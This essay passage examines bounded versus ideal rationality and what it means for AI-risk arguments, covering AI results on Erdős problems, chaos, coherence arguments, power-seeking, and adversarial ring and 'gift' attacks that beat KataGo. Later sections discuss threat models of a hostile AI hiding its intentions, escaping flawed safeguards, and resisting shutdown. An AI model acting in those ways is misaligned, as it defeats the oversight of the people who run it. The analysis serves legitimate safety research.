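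The AI researcher François Chollet goes further in taking resources into account. As Ord describes his view, intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new abilities, not the abilities themselves. By that standard, a person who learns a game in an hour may be more intelligent than a machine that plays it better after millions of practice games.

### Solved games

Some games allow a direct comparison with perfect play. In 2007, after a computation begun in 1989, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, far fewer than chess. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) mentions checkers as a problem on which no further improvement is possible, however intelligent the player.

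At least one human checkers player was already close to that limit, which answers Hutter's question for checkers. In 1992, the world champion Marion Tinsley played Schaeffer's program Chinook and won four games, lost two and drew 33. He had lost fewer than ten games in the previous four decades.

Computers cannot search chess to the end, but programmers have worked backward from the final positions to build complete tables for every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Comparing human play with these tables has revealed large errors. In the late 1970s, the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a king and queen against a king and rook, while a computer with a complete table played the defense. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves. After 45 moves, Browne saw that he could not win before the 50-move limit. He studied the ending, tried again from another position,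 and succeeded on the 50th move.

Experts can also agree on something false. Chess books had long treated two bishops against a knight as generally a draw. In 1983, Ken Thompson's tables showed that the bishops nearly always win, although it can take them 66 moves.

Even perfect play can fall short of ideal rationality. The tables give all drawn positions the same value because they are computed for an opponent who never makes a mistake. An agent that maximizes expected utility would steer a weak opponent toward the drawn positions where people most often make mistakes. A program that never loses at checkers could therefore win fewer games than an ideally rational player.

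### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is useful for measuring how far an agent falls short of ideal rationality because a solver does not have to collect any data. A logically omniscient agent who knew the axioms would already know every theorem that follows from them.

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a test based on problems posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalog of them, chose 68 that were unsolved in August and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, which each had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released solved 2 of the 68,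 and the other four models solved none.

Epoch AI made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra. Across all attempts, the model solved 5 of the 68 problems at least once. Erdős posed one of them in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections add up to the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also have this property, and their largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

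The score may have risen from 2 to 5 for reasons other than more computation. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run, but some of the extra attempts had larger budgets, others used a different setup, and the number of attempts varied between problems. Repetition alone can also produce a lucky success, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of the additional problems in only one of three attempts each.

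*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a complication in the official run that allows a slightly better comparison. OpenAI had not published its prices, so Epoch AI measured spending at an older model's rates, which turned out to be about half the real ones. The attempts therefore continued until they had cost around $550. GPT-6 Astra also disproved the 1931 conjecture in that run, but Epoch AI did not count the solution because it cost $405, which was over the limit. Nearly doubling the budget thus brought one more solution, though even this comparison is imperfect because the model paced its work according to the wrong prices.

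Spending more money did not solve most of the remaining problems. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts on 56 of them, between two and five on each, and all failed. These failures may make the models look worse at mathematics than they are, since a model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before translating it into Lean. For an earlier Erdős problem, the proof was 18 pages in English but 1.2 million lines in Lean.

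The results were soon out of date. By October 29, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and machines had solved 17 of the 68. Many of the solutions came from a large collection of proofs that OpenAI released on October 6. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved at least 372 of 4,000 problems, or about 9 percent. OpenAI did not disclose which problems the model had failed to solve, so outsiders cannot tell what kinds they were.

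Models do much better on problems that mathematicians already know how to solve. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, used ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that uses the same model with more computation and organizes the work differently, solved nine for $1,888, about 50 times the cost. Because the organization also differs, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computation either.

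On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. Understanding AI cautions that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

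djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, concludes that the leading AI systems have become superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. This may well be right, but it is a claim about their lead over people. At the end of October, 51 of Bloom's 68 conjectures were still open, and a logically omniscient agent would have settled every one that the axioms can settle. Even that number is unknown. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that some of the conjectures might be neither provable nor disprovable, in which case even an ideal agent could not score 100 percent.

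### Irrationality and ignorance

Outside mathematics, an agent can be wrong because it reasoned badly or because it lacked information, but only bad reasoning counts as distance from the ideal. In the medical test described earlier, someone with a positive result has about a 9 percent chance of being ill. A doctor who says 90 percent has reasoned badly, while an ideally rational doctor says 9 percent and still doesn't know whether the patient is ill. Thinking longer would not change the ideal doctor's estimate, but a second, independent positive test would raise it to about 50 percent.

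How much data an ideal learner needs depends on how complicated the world is. Ray Solomonoff proved a bound for the method of prediction that AIXI uses, which Özkural restates. Suppose the method has to predict a sequence of bits that comes from a program H bits long. At each step, one takes the difference between the probability it gives and the true probability, and squares it. The expected total of these squares, however long the sequence, is at most

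½ × H × ln 2,

or about 0.35 × H. For a program of 1,000 bits, the total is at most 347. If the program always determines the next bit, a guess no better than a coin flip adds 0.25 to the total, so the learner can be that uncertain at most about 1,390 times. This is remarkably fast learning, yet even this learner starts out ignorant and has to make its observations before it can predict well.

### Chaos

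In a chaotic system, small errors in measurement grow exponentially, so even an agent that knows the exact laws loses track of what will happen. If δ is the error in the first measurement and Δ is the largest error at which a forecast is still useful, the forecast remains useful for roughly

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ),

where λ is the rate at which errors grow. The measurement error appears inside a logarithm, so making the measurement ten times more precise adds the same amount of time whether it was poor or excellent to begin with.

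Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every day and a half, thermometers are accurate to 0.1 °C, and a forecast is useful as long as it is within 3 °C. The forecast is then useful for about 7 days, the time it takes the error to grow by a factor of 30. Thermometers ten times as accurate would extend this to about 12 days, and a thousandfold improvement to about 22. Temperature alone does not determine the weather, but detailed simulations give a similar result. In 2019, the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found that reducing today's measurement errors tenfold would add up to five days to forecasts of day-to-day weather.

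The real atmosphere is probably less predictable than the formula implies. Errors in small features such as thunderstorms double within hours and then spread to larger ones, so each further improvement in precision extends the forecast by less than the one before. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this might limit forecasts to a few weeks however accurate the measurements were, a limit that faster computers would not remove.

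In 2023, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, examined what chaos would mean for a superintelligence, using pinball as one example. If each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's position by five, an error the width of an atom (10^-10 meters) grows after 12 bounces to more than two centimeters, nearly the width of the ball. A machine that knew the starting position to the nearest atom could not predict where the ball would be after those 12 bounces.

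But chaos restricts what an ideal reasoner could know more than what it could achieve, because an agent often doesn't need a long or detailed forecast. A good pinball player stops the ball on a flipper before aiming again, so each shot requires predicting only a bounce or two. Averages can also be predictable even when details aren't. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but it's safe to predict that July will be warmer than January.

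### Rival agents

Other agents are hard to predict for a different reason: they can respond to being predicted. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random wins, draws and loses a third of the time each against any opponent, so an ideally rational opponent does no better than a child would.

Agents that don't choose at random are also hard to predict if they are about as powerful as the predictor. Suppose a machine thinks for an hour before it acts. A rival with a copy of its program and data can find out what it will do by running the copy, but on an equally fast computer this also takes an hour, and by then the machine has acted. A rival a thousand times faster would need less than four seconds. A machine might therefore find it easy to predict slower agents but almost impossible to predict agents as fast as itself.

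No computer program can run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains another AIXI. If two AIXIs met, neither would have the correct hypothesis about the other. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found a theoretical solution that uses a larger set of possible worlds, including worlds where agents reason about one another. This solution still requires more than any computer can do.

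Financial markets show the effect. A trader who discovers a pattern in prices makes money by trading on it, and the trades tend to remove the pattern. If all traders become better analysts together, they may still predict prices no better than before. An agent's results can even get worse while its reasoning stays the same, because its rivals have improved.

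## Whether the shortfall from ideal rationality changes the case for AI risk

One objection to arguments about AI risk is that they assume a perfection no machine can have. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. No physical agent can be ideally rational.
2. Some arguments about AI risk treat a superhuman AI as a perfect maximizer of expected utility, or as a strategist who never makes a mistake.
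3. Therefore, those arguments do not describe any system that could exist.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. No agent could check a few hundred beliefs for consistency by going through every combination, and Church's theorem rules out settling every question of first-order logic. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that a real agent is part of the world it acts on, whereas traditional models place it outside. The agent's model of the world has to fit inside that world, so the model must leave things out.

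The second premise is true of some arguments. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that agents with many different goals would have reason to seek power, explicitly assuming that they maximize expected utility. He calls this assumption substantive but standard in the field. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a serious drawback that this model of agents requires unlimited computation.

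Superhuman agents would fall short of ideal rationality, but that alone does little to weaken the case for AI risk, because a model can be wrong in detail and right about what matters. A ship's navigator can treat Earth as a perfect sphere and still reach port, while a surveyor who did the same would put a border in the wrong place. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats the idealized model as a useful approximation, noting that real actors count as agents even though they maximize utility only approximately. The shortfall therefore weakens an argument about AI risk only if the argument's conclusion depends on the agent making no mistakes.

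### Simon's objection applied to a superhuman agent

Simon's point that people use shortcuts and settle for good enough applies equally to machines that beat them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, uses a neural network to narrow its search, as AlphaGo did. It plays the move that looks best when the search ends, although a better one may exist. Faster hardware lets it examine more positions, but it still has to stop before it has examined them all.

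A more general AI would have to do the same with plans, forecasts and beliefs. This is one reason to take seriously Ord's 2026 warning not to assume that an intelligence explosion would produce an omniscient or perfectly rational AI.

Tarsney's argument about power, however, does not depend on the agent being perfect. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its preferences at random, and then asks what most such agents would pursue. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a free choice among nine outcomes and the other leading only to a tenth. Each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, so a perfect maximizer takes the first door 90 percent of the time. An agent that picks the wrong door one time in ten still takes the first door 82 percent of the time. The tendency to take the first door disappears only if the agent chooses no better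 than chance.

For a satisficer, the result depends on how high its standard is. Suppose each outcome has a random value between 0 and 100, and the agent looks behind the single-outcome door first. If it accepts anything above 50, it stops there half the time. If it accepts only values above 90, it moves on to the other door nine times out of ten. A satisficer with a low standard therefore has less reason to seek power, while one with a high standard behaves much like a maximizer.

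A satisficer might also build a maximizer, as the researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2011. Suppose an AI has to find a plan with an expected profit of at least €1 million. Writing a program that maximizes profit may meet that standard, and may be easier than working out a plan in detail. The standard neither rules out this option nor favors it, so an AI that thinks of a harmless plan first will take that one. Satisficing therefore does not guarantee safety, though satisficers may still be less dangerous than maximizers.

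Tarsney's own reservations have little to do with irrationality. He proves that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its goals. He also thinks the tendency to seek power predicts behavior better when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Other philosophers are more doubtful. Tarsney reports that Dmitri Gallow accepts that some things are useful for most goals but does not think power is one of them, and that David Thorstad finds the existing mathematical results too weak to support worries about catastrophe. These objections would apply even to an ideally rational AI.

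### Why bounded agents want to be less bounded

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that an AI able to change itself would try to become more rational. An agent with conflicting preferences wastes resources, so it gains by removing the conflict if it notices it. For example, an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples may pay a cent for each exchange until it has the apple it started with and three cents less.

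This reasoning requires only that small improvements benefit the agent, not that it ever reach the ideal. But finding and fixing a conflict also takes computation, so a bounded agent should leave a conflict alone if fixing it would use more resources than the conflict wastes. Omohundro's argument therefore predicts that agents will become more coherent where incoherence wastes a lot, but not that they will become fully coherent.

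An agent with limited computation also has a reason to seek resources that does not apply to an ideally rational agent. It can use more chips and electricity to plan further ahead and catch more of its own mistakes, whereas a logically omniscient agent gains nothing from a faster computer because it already knows every answer the computer could calculate. In this respect, the shortfall from ideal rationality strengthens the case that an AI would try to acquire resources.

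### Coherence arguments and their critics

Omohundro's idea led to a series of "coherence arguments" that advanced AI would act as if it maximized expected utility. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) divides the reasoning into three claims.

| Claim | What it means |
|---|---|
| Exploitability | If an agent doesn't act as an expected-utility maximizer, someone can offer it a series of trades that it will accept and that leave it certainly worse off |
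| Avoidance | Advanced AI will not be open to such exploitation |
| Informativeness | Knowing that an AI acts as if it maximized expected utility helps people predict what it will do |

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) disputes the argument from exploitability. An expected-utility maximizer must have complete preferences, which means that for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent. Thornley gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. But they may still have no preference after the dollar is added, in which case their preferences are incomplete.

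Such a person seems open to exploitation. They might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley answers that they can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Since they gave up the egg and the dollar, they would refuse the egg alone. He shows that an agent can always follow this rule without acting against its preferences, provided it knows which trades are coming and can work out its own later choices.

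Thornley traces the mistake to Omohundro, who he says overlooked completeness. He has since applied this point in a proposal to train AI to have gaps in its preferences about how long it keeps running, so that it would not give up anything to avoid being shut down. But a bounded agent with incomplete preferences may not foresee every trade, so it may still lose the dollar. Thornley would blame the agent's knowledge or reasoning rather than its preferences. That is a fair defense of incomplete preferences, but it does not prevent the loss.

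Bales rejects exploitability for a different reason. An agent that will pay one penny to avoid any risk of a disaster, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a trillion, violates continuity, another condition for maximizing expected utility. The behavior is odd, but the agent gets a little safety for its penny, so the trade is not a certain loss. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness works when the aim is to predict AI behavior. According to Harris's summary of the paper, Bales also rejects avoidance and informativeness.

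Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also argues that one can't predict anything from the fact that an AI maximizes some utility function without knowing something about the function. Even a robot that does nothing but twitch maximizes a utility function that values exactly those twitches.

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that the theorems exist and that the post needed a better case against completeness. Thornley does not dispute the validity of the cited theorems, but he denies that any of them proves that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk a needless loss. The critics of coherence arguments are right on that point, and even Tarsney, who assumes expected-utility maximization, is skeptical of coherence arguments for it.

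Yudkowsky's argument is more modest than the one Thornley attacks. He argues that if people can easily predict how an agent will defeat its own aims, strong enough optimization should already have removed the flaw. His argument allows an agent to have any number of inconsistencies that people can't find.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

Yudkowsky calls an agent of this kind "efficient". Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to an observer, within some field, if the observer can't systematically predict its errors. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but people should not be able to predict that its guess will be 10 percent too high, because it could predict that too and correct the guess. Similarly, share prices are often wrong, but few investors can reliably tell whether they are too high or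 too low.

The same idea applies to plans. If someone predicts that an AI will make paperclips by one method, and a person can think of a better one within five minutes, the prediction is probably wrong. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* suggests picturing such an AI as a device that outputs whichever action leads to the most paperclips. The picture is meant as a guide to the agent's choices, not to its power.

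Efficiency is a much lower standard than ideal rationality, and it depends on who is looking for mistakes. Around 2015, according to Arbital, an ordinary person could not spot a mistake by a leading chess program, but a grandmaster with hours to think sometimes could. Companies are not efficient even relative to ordinary investors, since their share prices often rise when they fire a chief executive whose mistakes many people had noticed for years.

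The main weakness is in the argument that a superintelligence would be efficient. The AI could carry out any line of reasoning that people use to predict its errors, but a bounded agent can't carry out every line available to it, so it has to choose which of its own judgments to check. People who concentrate on a single agent, with plenty of time and computers, might find an error it never looked for.

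### How a weak player beat superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They reasoned that the program must have weaknesses because perfect play in Go is out of reach, but that these might be very hard to find. They trained a second program, the adversary, against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. The adversary learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but could not look inside the network.

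The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game while behind on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against a KataGo that did not search ahead, after using 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another adversary against the repaired program. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often doesn't show that it is losing until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo, or roughly six years on a single graphics chip. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

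One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned the trick from the game records. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat anyone. Other people have used the trick against several other leading programs.

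KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two more defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one defense, KataGo and an adversary took turns improving against each other for nine rounds. For the other, the researchers built a new program around a vision transformer, a type of neural network that may be better at processing the whole board at once.

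| Program under attack | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | Adapted ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained longer | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained longer | New ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained longer | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
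| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Small ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Dense ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid it. Pelrine also copied this attack, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. The transformer program is a slightly weaker test because its makers estimated that it played just below superhuman level.

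Searching further helped every program in the table with figures at two levels of search. But KataGo still lost most of its games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer. The defenses also worked well against attacks the program had already seen. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough variety of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

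### What the Go results say about general agents

These results refute the claim that a superhuman agent can't be exploited. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* instead concludes that a program that loses to people in this way should not be called superhuman. Whether KataGo is superhuman depends on the range of tasks, since it plays ordinary games far better than any human, but not games against someone who knows the trick.

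The KataGo results also show that efficiency depends on the observer's tools. People had been playing against KataGo and studying its moves since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had found the weakness. After a computer found it, an expert could learn to exploit it and novices could understand how to defend against it.

A general AI might be harder to exploit than KataGo, which does not learn between games and so can lose a thousand times in the same way. An AI with a memory might notice the pattern. The researchers also had a copy of KataGo to practice on, whereas people trying to stop a hostile AI might get only one attempt. But Go favors the defender, because an attacker can only place stones or pass, and the program trains against an opponent that is trying to beat it. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in the open-ended world. The Go results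 are therefore a reason to expect exploitable weaknesses in general agents, but they don't show how easily people could find or use them.

### Which arguments need a nearly perfect agent

Arguments that rely on exact predictions of an AI's behavior depend most on the assumption that it is close to ideally rational. For example, the argument that an AI would reject a plan because another would produce more paperclips works only if the AI would think of the other plan. The claim that a hostile AI would hide its intentions faultlessly until it was certain to win also assumes near-ideal rationality. An AI with bounded rationality might misjudge its chances, act too early and fail, which would warn people of the danger.

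The claim that an AI would escape any imperfect safeguard does not require the AI to be a faultless strategist. Suppose a safeguard has ten flaws and the AI has an even chance of finding each, independently of the others. It will find at least one 99.9 percent of the time, and one may be enough. A safeguard with a single flaw would stop the same AI half the time. How much the AI's fallibility reduces the risk therefore depends heavily on how good the safeguard is.

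Many other arguments require only an advantage over people. An AI could outcompete companies or win a war without being efficient, let alone ideally rational. One reader commented on the Arbital page on efficiency that few arguments about superintelligence depend on efficiency, and that the safety problem does not change in kind when a system becomes smarter than people in every way. In reply, a defender of the concept conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires.

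An AI's advantage over people has to hold up against opponents who adapt. KataGo was far better at Go than human players, but it still lost to a person who knew its weakness. People who could study an AI in advance might find similar weaknesses, although they could not count on it.

### Dangers that come from being bounded

Some dangers exist only because an AI falls short of the ideal. For example, a powerful AI with good intentions could make a serious mistake. KataGo's errors show that a powerful AI can be confidently wrong in situations that a human beginner would handle correctly, so its usual success is a poor guide to its performance in unfamiliar cases. Wang and colleagues mention automated trading and self-driving vehicles as areas where similar failures could be disastrous.

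An AI can also do more damage than the people it replaces while making fewer mistakes per decision. An official who makes 100 decisions a day and gets 1 percent wrong makes one mistake a day. An AI that makes a million decisions a day and gets 0.01 percent wrong makes 100. If many copies of the AI are used, they may all make the same mistake at once, with no colleague who sees the case differently. Even separately developed systems can share a weakness. The ring attack, for example, also worked against other Go programs.

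Anyone who looks for exploitable errors can also find them. Even if an AI has no dangerous goals of its own, a criminal or a hostile government might manipulate it while its owners trust it, much as a weak player can steer KataGo into a losing position.

Finally, a bounded agent may fail to preserve its goals. Tarsney describes the common argument that an AI would protect its current goals, because it would be less likely to achieve them if it came to have different ones. But *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent in the physical world consists of parts that can change and work against one another. An AI that rewrites itself or designs a successor has to predict how the new system will behave, and may be wrong. Even an AI that began with goals its makers approved of could therefore produce one that does not share them.
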